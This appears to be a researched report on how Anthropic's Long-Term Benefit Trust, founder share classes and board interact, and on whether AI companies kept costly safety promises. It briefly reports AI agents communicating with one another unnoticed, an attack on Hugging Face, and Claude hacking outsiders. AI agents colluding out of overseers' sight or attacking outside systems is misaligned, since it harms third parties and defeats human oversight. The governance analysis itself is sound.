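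The public can also put pressure on OpenAI, as campaigners did when they helped make the restructuring a political issue. That worked because OpenAI had announced its plan and needed the attorneys general not to object. Campaigners could not fight a decision to shorten a safety test in the same way, because they would probably learn of it only after something had gone wrong.

Even employees may not recognise a danger in time to warn an attorney general or safety committee. In May 2026, two months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, a team at the company noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating with one another, but did not understand what this meant.

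## Can Anthropic's founders override its Long-Term Benefit Trust?

Anthropic's founders cannot override the Long-Term Benefit Trust on their own, but they probably can if the company's employees support them. The trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors, which gives it control of the board. The founders hold most of the votes on nearly every other shareholder decision. Neither side can rewrite the company's charter without the other, so the outcome of a serious dispute would probably depend on who can change or end the trust.

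### The trust as Anthropic designed it

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 and created a special class of stock, Class T, for it to hold. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the aim as giving directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance profit and public benefit when a decision's consequences reach far beyond the company. Five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic would choose some of its directors, and eventually most of them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust, says the company regarded it as "a kind of modest experiment".

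Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, and the trustees have chosen their own successors since. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Zinner explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that a majority of the trustees appoints each new one after notifying the board committee that handles nominations. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, so the founders hear about a candidate in advance and can argue against the choice, but notice does not let them block it.

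In October 2026 the trust had four members and an empty seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chaired it. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist whose appointment Kahn reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, was no longer a member.

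Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have, but none of the four current trustees made a career in it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This is fair, though perhaps less damning than it sounds. The trustees choose directors and do not assess models, and Bernanke knows more than most safety researchers about making unpopular decisions while markets panic. But the trustees also have to judge whether the directors are asking the company's engineers the right questions, and at least one safety specialist would help them do that.

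### A majority that lasted five weeks

The trust gained the right to elect directors in stages. Anthropic originally expected it to elect a majority by 2027, but Zinner dates its right to elect four of the seven directors to February 2026. On 14 April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as Popular AI notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). His appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority for the first time. The other three were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Jay Kreps, a software executive.

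Kreps stepped down on 22 May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to loops. That left three directors appointed by the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. So for more than four months, Dario Amodei could win an ordinary board vote against all the trust's directors if his sister and Razavi sided with him.

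Nothing suggests that he did. The seat may be vacant because it is hard to find a suitable director with no ties to Anthropic, which does business with much of the technology industry; loops supposes that Kreps left over a conflict of interest. Still, the Trust has to fill its seats to get the board majority it is entitled to.

According to Zinner, one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. Whoever can withhold that approval can limit the trust to three directors, one short of a majority.

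### The kill switch

In 2023, Anthropic provided three ways to change the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the board or with the stockholders, or a large enough supermajority of stockholders could make the change without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who designed the trust called the third route "a kind of failsafe". The required supermajority would grow as Anthropic gained experience with the trust and developed more powerful technology. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has written about the guardians of OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, discussed this "kill switch" with Fortune (2026).

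Anthropic did not disclose how large the supermajority had to be or publish the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that stockholders might be able to overrule or abolish the trust on terms that nobody outside could check. This objection was strong because, if a handful of large investors could end the trust, the trustees would have to avoid seriously annoying them, and the public would never see the trustees holding back.

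The Financial Times later reported, before the company listed, that the threshold was 85%. At that level, holders of a little more than 15% of the votes could save the trust by withholding them, which is fairly strong protection. But the protection is weakest when the most is at stake, because investors who disagree about almost everything else might well vote together to keep several hundred billion dollars.

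There is also a good argument for a kill switch. Trustees who choose their own successors could become reckless, lazy or eccentric, and someone needs to be able to remove them. Fried complained to Fortune that the Ben & Jerry's directors "couldn't easily be removed", however much damage they did to Unilever. But the switch can also be used against trustees who are doing their job well at great expense to investors. Much therefore depends on who holds it, and the 2026 listing changed that.

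### Five classes of stock

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of shares for Dario Amodei and six co-founders, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* first reported. The October prospectus set out the full structure, and the final version in November kept the same division of power.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
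|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share on general matters, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
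| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |

The general vote covers mergers, charter amendments, shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Issuing more Class A shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1%.

Class N shares, by contrast, carry ownership without a general vote. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock, according to Zinner, and have no say in general votes. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares when Anthropic listed. The company also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of its stock, into its own Public Benefit Fund (Lichtenberg). They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share if its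 owner sells it to an unrelated buyer.

Investors also lost the right to elect their own director. Before the listing, they elected Razavi through their preferred shares. That seat is now filled by the general vote, in which the founders have a majority. The listing did not change the trust's four seats, but it gave the founders enough votes to decide all of the other three.

### How seven people cast one vote

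The two Amodeis share control of the Class F share with five other co-founders: Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic has long described as a co-founder, is not one of them. The company told The Next Web that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", as Dina reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026). A contract therefore defines which of Anthropic's founders share control.

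The group decides how to vote the share by majority, which takes four of its seven members, so the Amodeis need at least two of the others. Dario Amodei has much less power here than Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk, who can each decide alone how to vote their shares.

If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes follow the Class A votes in proportion. Suppose that one founder has left, the other six split evenly over a merger, and 70% of the Class A votes are in favour. The merger then gets

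0.7 × 50.1% + 0.7 × 49.9% = 70%

of the total. The founders' share has no effect on the outcome, and the ordinary shareholders decide. This gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences in private, since a public split hands the decision to Wall Street.

The Class F share ends when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the group for 90 days, which would require five of them to leave. If only three remained, two of them could cast 50.1% of the votes in a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

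Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price. Those shares carry votes, so together the founders hold several percentage points more than 50.1% of the vote. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and keep a say over the Class F share. The votes on some donated stock may also stay with the founders. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable proxies filed with the prospectus, under which the chief executive votes the shares of two charities.

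When founders give away stock but keep their voting power, the effect on accountability is mixed. They have less to gain from an unsafe but profitable release, but they also have less to lose from running the company badly, which is the usual argument for having the people who control a company own a large stake in it.

### Who can end the trust now?

Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its October prospectus. This met a demand from loops, who had argued weeks earlier that the public had an interest in seeing the trust's rules.

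Loops had also looked for an override in the company's earlier charter and found none. Converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. Delaware law offers similar protection. It generally gives a class of stockholders a separate vote on any charter amendment that would damage its special rights, and the trust is the only holder of Class T. Anyone who wants to defeat the trust therefore has to use the trust agreement instead of the charter.

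Mowshowitz reads the new documents to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) supports this reading. It reported in September that the employees' special stock would provide tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Those ties would most likely be between the founders and the trust.

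The 85% threshold predates the founders' share, so it may not be the current rule. If such a threshold applied to the general vote, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9%, which is about 70% of all the Class A votes. Their own Class A shares would supply some of these, and outside shareholders who expected the company to earn more without the trust might well supply the rest.

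Whichever rule applies, outside investors can no longer use the kill switch against the founders' wishes, because together they hold less than half of the general vote. In 2023 the switch protected investors against the trustees. It is now mainly a power of the founders, who can block others from using it but need allies to use it themselves.

If Mowshowitz is right, the employees are therefore the most important check on the founders. They know far more about the company than its shareholders do, and a founder who wanted to abolish the trust for a plainly bad reason would have to persuade thousands of them, some of whom would talk to journalists. But they are not neutral, because the founders hire them, promote them and set their pay, and many own stock that would be worth more if Anthropic grew faster. Employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock, as Rijo reports, so someone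 who resigns in protest and joins one also loses the vote.

In 2023, OpenAI's staff forced its board to reinstate co-founder Sam Altman even though they had no vote. Anthropic has given the same combination of founders and staff a formal role.

### Five conflicts

The rules are easier to judge when applied to particular disputes. Unless stated otherwise, in each dispute below the founders agree with each other and the trust has filled all four of its seats.

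#### The trust's directors want to dismiss the chief executive

The directors win, at least at first, because four of the board's seven votes are enough to dismiss a chief executive. The founders' 50.1% gives them no votes on the board, and they cannot use it to remove directors whom the trust elected. SpaceX's board, by contrast, cannot dismiss Musk as chief executive.

Dario Amodei told Bloomberg in June 2026 that Anthropic's governance body could dismiss him at any time, Sina's *AI巨头CEO自曝* (2026) reported. At that time, only three of the board's six directors were the trust's. Amodei could not have broken a tie over his own job because of his conflict of interest, but a tied motion would normally fail. To dismiss him, the trust would have had to fill its empty seat first or win over one of the other directors.

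Making Amodei's dismissal last would be harder than dismissing him. The founders control the general vote, so they could keep him on the board. They could also ask employees to help them overrule the trust, and if that succeeded, a new majority could reinstate him. No charter can determine whether employees would follow him, so the directors would have to explain the dismissal to the staff immediately and convincingly, which OpenAI's board failed to do.

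A dismissed founder might also lose his place in the group that votes the Class F share, depending on the founders' agreement. Even so, the other six would keep the 50.1%.

#### The founders want a release that those directors oppose

The founders have the advantage over the trust in decisions about model releases because they run the company. According to Popular AI, the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trustees cannot veto a release and can influence it only through the directors they have chosen, who would have to learn of it, call a meeting and win a vote before it happened.

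Narasimhan and Liddell, both appointed by the trust, make up the board's safety and risk committee (KSL), so they should see warnings earlier than most outside directors would. The pre-listing charter also entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions. Loops gives the example of Anthropic transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Such a transfer is different from putting a new model on sale to customers, which happens every few months.

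If the four directors acted in time and ordered a delay, Amodei would have to comply or risk dismissal, and the dispute would turn into the first conflict. The board's power is therefore real but hard to use. Directors who would readily postpone a release by three weeks might hesitate if enforcing their decision could mean losing the chief executive and half of the research staff. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release directly, which is much easier.

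#### The founders want to drop the mission

The trust's directors can stop the founders from rewriting the mission. Changing Anthropic's stated public benefit, or giving up its status as a public benefit corporation, requires a charter amendment, and four directors can decline to propose one. The founders could not use their majority to make either change until they had overcome the trust's opposition.

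The founders can veto amendments that would make the mission stricter as well as those that would loosen it. For example, if the trust's directors proposed an amendment committing the company never to release a model that failed a particular safety test, the founders could vote it down.

Anthropic has also planned for someone else acquiring the trust's stock. KSL reports that Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the charter's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". This would stop a new owner from openly ignoring the mission but would do little more, because those provisions let directors decide how to balance the public's interests against the shareholders'.

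If the founders departed from the mission in practice without changing its wording, the trust's only remedy would be to judge their conduct for itself and replace the directors or, through them, the management.

#### The founders and the staff oppose the trust

On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and staff would win a conflict over ending the trust or reducing its powers. This override matters most because, if they lost a dispute over a dismissal or a charter amendment, they could end or weaken the trust and then try again.

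During the campaign, the trustees could replace any of their directors who wavered, and the board could dismiss the executives organising it. But using those powers against people who had the support of most of the staff would probably weaken the trust's position. Persuasion would be more useful, but the trustees have had little practice at it in public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary from the trust that takes up two of its roughly twenty pages. Anthropic intends to publish the report every year, which is welcome and more than Delaware law requires. Still, an employee who had to choose between Amodei and four trustees would know Amodei very well and hardly know the trustees.

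Whether this override is a defect depends on whether one worries more about the trustees or the founders. If the trustees tried something disastrous, such as closing the company in a way that sent its researchers to less careful competitors, the founders and staff together might be the best-informed people to stop them. But if the founders had come to care more about beating competitors than about safety, the staff's priorities would probably have been shifting the same way for years, and they might help the founders override the trustees.

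#### Outside investors oppose both

Outside investors cannot elect a director, pass a proposal or accept a takeover bid without the founders' support. Class A shareholders have at most 49.9% of the general vote, and that includes the founders' own Class A shares. Amazon and Google, which together own 28% of the company, cannot vote on these questions at all.

Investors would have the final say on general matters only if the founders were deadlocked or the Class F share had ended. They can sell their shares or, if they hold enough, sue, but the suits they are most likely to bring would allege too much concern for the public.

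Several of Anthropic's shareholders are also its suppliers and lenders, which gives some of them more leverage than their shares do. When it listed, Anthropic had about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all of them for computing power and infrastructure. Rijo found that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom, a chip company, had agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent on equipment. As Zinner observes, these contracts give suppliers rights that their stock does not, but the existence of these rights does not prove that anyone has used them to pressure the company.

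Still, an investor could influence Anthropic more by negotiating over chips than by attending the annual meeting. Revenue targets reward growth regardless of who sits on the board. Even if the founders and the trust fully agreed that a model should be delayed, they might not be able to afford the delay. The roughly $117 billion that Anthropic kept from the listing and the accompanying private sale should make that less likely for a while, because it can now pay many of its bills without supplier credit.

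### Why have both founders and a trust?

KSL reports that Anthropic explains the founders' share by saying the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Without the founders' votes, the company's new public shareholders would have elected three directors and been able to block any charter amendment. They might also have accepted the trust for a few years and then organised against it. The founders' votes therefore protect the trust from investors, and the trust is supposed to protect the public from the founders' mistakes.

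The first half of that argument is convincing. Since the listing, no outside investor has been able to remove a trustee, choose a director or force a sale, so the commercial pressure that critics expected to overwhelm AI companies' missions has to come through contracts and employees. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the same forum, describes the trust and the board as weak, opaque and influenced by investors. The charge of opacity was fair until October 2026 but is less fair now. Investors' formal influence has also shrunk, but the post's broader claim that fundraising and competition drive the company's decisions could be true even if investors had no votes.

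The trust can appoint directors who will question the founders closely and who ordinarily have the authority to overrule them. But the founders chose the trust's original design, manage the company it is supposed to supervise, and may be able to remove its powers with the help of their employees. Popular AI argues that the structure may protect long-term research from impatient shareholders while leaving decisions about safety and access to a small group. Customers and the public have no part in choosing the founders or the trustees.

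Anthropic could rightly reply that any stronger trust would have recreated the danger Fried sees in guardians whom nobody can dismiss. The company had to give someone the final word, and it chose the people already running the business, subject to their staff's agreement. A panel of outsiders, a court or a public official could have held the same power with less stake in the result.

### When the founders have gone

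The balance will change as the founders leave. Once the Class F share ends, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. Ordinary shareholders would elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose, and might vote on only one of them in a typical year. Companies once commonly used such staggered boards to fend off hostile takeovers, because a bidder needs more than one annual election to replace most of the directors.

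Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. Its Class T share has no expiry date, its directors would still be a majority of the board, and the founders would no longer have enough votes as a group to oppose it. The five trustees would have chosen one another, perhaps over several generations, and hardly any would have met the people who set up the trust. They would be well protected against anyone who wanted to make the company abandon its mission, but shareholders, staff and the public would be in a poor position to object if the trustees abandoned it themselves.

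## Have stated missions held when they cost the companies something?

AI companies have sometimes given up money or political favour for their stated missions, but they have also weakened or dropped several promises that were likely to become expensive to keep. In almost every known case, managers made the decision, and no one appointed to protect the mission visibly changed it.

### Comparing structure with conduct

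Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compared Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to find out whether a company's legal structure affects how it behaves. If it does, Anthropic should act differently from Google DeepMind, which is part of a conventional corporation, when money and mission conflict. OpenAI's structure has changed twice, which also allows a comparison over time.

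Lévesque looks particularly at what happens when the companies raise capital and sell shares to the public. She finds that financial interest prevails at all three, which she attributes to the enormous cost of training and running AI systems. Anthropic, for instance, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In a summary published two weeks before the full study, *Coming Soon* (2026), she predicts that stock market listings will further weaken the incentive to put the mission first, but also give activist shareholders new opportunities.

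The record supports her view that a company's structure alone does not make it keep its promises. Her claim that the companies resolve *any* tension in favour of money is harder to defend, because one clear exception would refute it. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 includes at least one good candidate.

### DeepMind's independence and Google's weapons pledge

Google never published the membership of the ethics board it agreed to when it bought DeepMind, and there is no public record of the board blocking anything. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a stronger guarantee, a separate legal structure similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

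Granting DeepMind's request would have required Google to pay for research it could not fully direct. DeepMind had lost hundreds of millions of pounds a year in the late 2010s, so Google's reluctance is understandable. DeepMind's founders had sold the company and had no votes to force Google to agree. Their case shows that founders are not always the people a mission needs protection from.

Google's promise about weapons began with an employee protest. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, employees leaked information about Project Maven, a US Defense Department project to classify drone video, and then signed an open letter against it. Google decided to leave the project. In June 2018 it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

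Google removed that list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Many people who care about humanity's future would agree. But keeping the pledge would also have kept Google out of military work that its competitors wanted, and Google's managers could drop it by editing a web page. The new principles still promise human oversight and respect for international law, which are much easier standards to meet than a ban. Google's staff had won the pledge in 2018 but could not prevent its removal.

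### OpenAI's computing power for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, another senior researcher, led the team.

The promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, not of what it would acquire later. If OpenAI's computing power had then quadrupled, the promised amount would have been only 5% of the new total. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received even that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left too, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen call these departures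 a "superalignment defection".

Computing power was scarce, and OpenAI could not use the safety researchers' share to train or sell products. Its executives decided how to divide the supply. The nonprofit's board, most of whose members had changed after Altman's return, did not publicly intervene. The promise included a number, which is rare, so the directors could easily have checked whether the company kept it. Outsiders had no way to check because OpenAI does not publish how it allocates its computing power.

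Safety concerns at OpenAI once delayed Microsoft's first $1 billion investment by several months, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article by The Information. Before training began on GPT-3, Dario Amodei's safety team at OpenAI reportedly worried that the model might reach AGI. OpenAI was then a small research organisation, with few customers whom a delay could affect.

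### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. It set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and required stronger safeguards at each. Anthropic promised to pause a model's development and release if the model was about to cross a threshold before the safeguards were ready. The company removed this promise in the third version of the policy, which it adopted on 24 February 2026.

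The promise had always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through earlier versions of the policy in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledged in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that it had been "easy to get the impression" that the commitment was binding. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

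#### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) said that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies were out of date by the time they finished. Anthropic also said that the American government was prioritising competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND, a research organisation, had called the strongest standard of protection against state hackers "currently not possible".

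The most important argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Suppose six companies each release a model that adds one chance in a thousand of a catastrophe. Each can say that if it paused alone, the total risk would fall only from about six in a thousand to five, and it would lose its place in the market. If all six reason this way, none pauses. Anthropic describes a real problem, but the same reasoning lets every company treat its own contribution as small. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed others to solve the problem together.

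Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations: when it has a clear lead, which it could use to make the model safe without being overtaken, and when every serious competitor has strong protections that Anthropic has yet to match. Waiting would do the company relatively little harm in either case. Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race against less careful companies, where a pause would harm it most.

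Anthropic dropped the old promise before keeping it required a sacrifice. In its policy, the company concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Critics can fairly say that Anthropic abandoned a commitment as soon as it looked burdensome, but changing it early also has advantages. Williams and Freund point out that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. The company could also have kept the promise in writing and used its escape clause when the time came. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that being honest about constraints was better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow.

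#### What Anthropic offered instead

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on its models' overall risks every three to six months. The reports also cover models used only internally that pose significantly greater risks than its public ones. A separate "roadmap" lists safety goals that Anthropic does not treat as firm commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system that searches for ways around its biological weapons safeguards.

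Meeting that goal is progress, but Anthropic set the target and judged the result, and the work did not require it to withhold a product. Anthropic also revises the policy often. Its version history (Anthropic, 2026) lists four more revisions between February and July.

#### The trust's part

The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees can therefore advise the board but cannot veto changes. In February 2026 the directors they had chosen were not yet a majority of the board. If the trustees objected to removing the promise, they did not do so publicly.

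The new version does give the trustees one significant power. According to Williams and Freund, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model partly on the grounds that it adds little to the risks competitors already create. This is a sensible check on the excuse a company in a race is most likely to abuse. But approving the report is a weaker power than vetoing the release, and the trustees are likely to come under pressure to approve it if the company is ready to launch.

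### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also cite the removal of the promise to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

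People with such different views could sign for different reasons, and the length of the list does not show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That could be true even if Anthropic takes more precautions than any other company, because the company with the most capable models may also be the most dangerous.

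In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, made a similar but more specific accusation that Anthropic is racing. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his list of evidence, which includes $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the fact that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Calvin also criticised a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration.

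Amodei replied that the chip deals and research spending were ordinary business and that the new policy was necessary for flexibility, but he accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. He argues that a safety-minded company has far more influence on the industry if it is at the frontier, a strategy Anthropic calls a "race to the top". This strategy makes most growth compatible with the mission, so the best evidence about Anthropic's sincerity comes from occasions when it gave up growth, and Amodei listed some of these.

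### Refusing the Defense Department

The dispute with the US Defense Department is the strongest item on Amodei's list. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without human control. The department, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei publicly refused in late February 2026, the same week Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

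President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI meanwhile reached its own agreement with the department.

Anthropic had sought the military contract, so it was not refusing military work as such. Publicity from the dispute also helped make Claude the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. But Amodei could not have counted on that when he defied a government that buys, regulates and can restrict AI. A company interested only in revenue would probably have looked harder for a compromise. This case fits Lévesque's finding least well.

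The decision appears to have been Amodei's, and there is no public sign that the trust had to push him. According to 凤凰网, some investors complained that he would not listen even to experienced technology executives about a threat as serious as the conflict with the Pentagon, and one said he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. A chief executive whom investors could easily replace might have given in.

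### Holding back models

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, on general sale. It first gave access to a limited group of organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The decision fits the company's mission well, since selling Mythos to everyone would have earned more but might have let criminals use it before others could protect themselves.

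Anthropic's trustees reportedly supported the limited release. This suggests that they knew about an important decision and cared about the public's interest in it, but it does not show how much power they have, because management wanted the same thing. A dispute in which the trustees wanted a delay and the founders did not would show much more.

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic made great sacrifices in some of its safety decisions, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see. For example, a shortage of computing power might have made Anthropic limit access to Mythos anyway. Amodei noted that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision on his list. That is a fair defence, since a good decision can have more than one reason, but it also means that no single decision can prove much about his motives.

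On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced a more general restriction. The company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Earlier in the year, Williams and Freund had said they were less worried than others about losing the promise to pause, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic has now paused releases even though the promise no longer applied, and its new shareholders could not prevent it.

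By early December the pause was less than a week old, so nobody yet knew what it would cost. A pause in general release also doesn't stop Anthropic from training stronger models or using them in its own research, which is what the Center for AI Safety's statement most objects to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes the company's steps towards the laws he proposes as "voluntary actions". Anthropic can therefore choose to end the pause. He also writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", which is a good reason for the public to want some say in those choices.

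### What the record cannot show

| Decision | Outcome | Cost of keeping the promise or principle | Who decided | Known part played by a guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's bid for independence, to 2021 | Refused | Control of a leading research unit | Google's management | None |
| Google's weapons pledge, 2025 | Dropped | Military and surveillance work | Google's management | Google had no guardian |
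| OpenAI's computing power for safety, 2023–24 | Reportedly not delivered | Less computing power for products | OpenAI's executives | The nonprofit's board did not publicly intervene |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | Dropped | Nothing yet, but possibly its position in the market | Chief executive and board | The policy required consultation with the trust |
| Anthropic's limits on military use, February 2026 | Kept | Government business and political favour | Apparently Amodei | None known |
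| Limited release of Mythos, April 2026 | Kept to a cautious release | Lost or delayed sales | Anthropic's management | The trustees reportedly supported it |
| Pause in general releases, November 2026 | In force in early December | Not yet known | Announced by Amodei | None known |

No guardian in the table is known to have forced managers to keep a promise they wanted to drop. The closest case in the companies' wider history is the intervention by the attorneys general in OpenAI's restructuring. A guardian can still be useful if it makes executives reluctant to propose something it would oppose. If Anthropic's managers had quietly given up a reckless plan because they expected the trust's directors to reject it, the table would not show it.

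The public rarely learns what a company has decided not to do. Counting the cases in the news cannot show how often a mission holds, because companies have good reason to publicise their sacrifices, while many broken promises become known only when someone resigns, leaks a document or sues. Anthropic's own reporting helps only a little. In her foreword to the company's public benefit report (Anthropic, 2026), Daniela Amodei says she would not expect anyone to take its progress "on faith". Her examples include Claude helping teams fighting Ebola and people repairing security flaws. These uses are valuable, but they also advertise the product. A list of profitable projects that Anthropic had rejected because of its mission would be better evidence.

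It is also impossible to separate the effects of a company's structure from those of the people who chose it. Founders who worry about safety are more likely both to set up a trust and to refuse a dangerous contract. Even if Anthropic consistently behaved better than Google, the trust might not be the reason, because the same founders might have refused the Defense Department at the head of a conventional company. There is no version of Anthropic without a trust to compare it with. Comparing OpenAI with its earlier self doesn't isolate the effect of structure either, because its products became much more valuable while its structure was changing.

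Companies most often justify the retreats by citing competition. Google cited a global contest for leadership, and an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Anthropic's pause in November suggests that a company can slow down alone, at least briefly. The argument may be sincere, and sometimes correct, but an executive can use it against almost any promise that has started to hold the company back, because such a promise will usually help its competitors.

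## What changes would make a controlling founder answerable?

Holding a founder accountable requires someone they must answer to, a standard to judge them by, information about what they did, and a consequence if they fall short. Most proposed reforms supply only one or two of these, and many need the founder's consent. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has enough votes to block any change to Meta's charter, so he could block every reform that depends on its shareholders. Lawmakers, courts and stock exchanges could act without his consent, although a founder can escape one state's company law by moving the company's legal home to another state.

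| Proposal | What it mainly supplies | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit on supervoting shares | Investors to answer to, and a consequence | The founder, a stock exchange or a legislature |
| Mission veto held by an independent body | Someone to answer to, and a consequence | The founder and the board |
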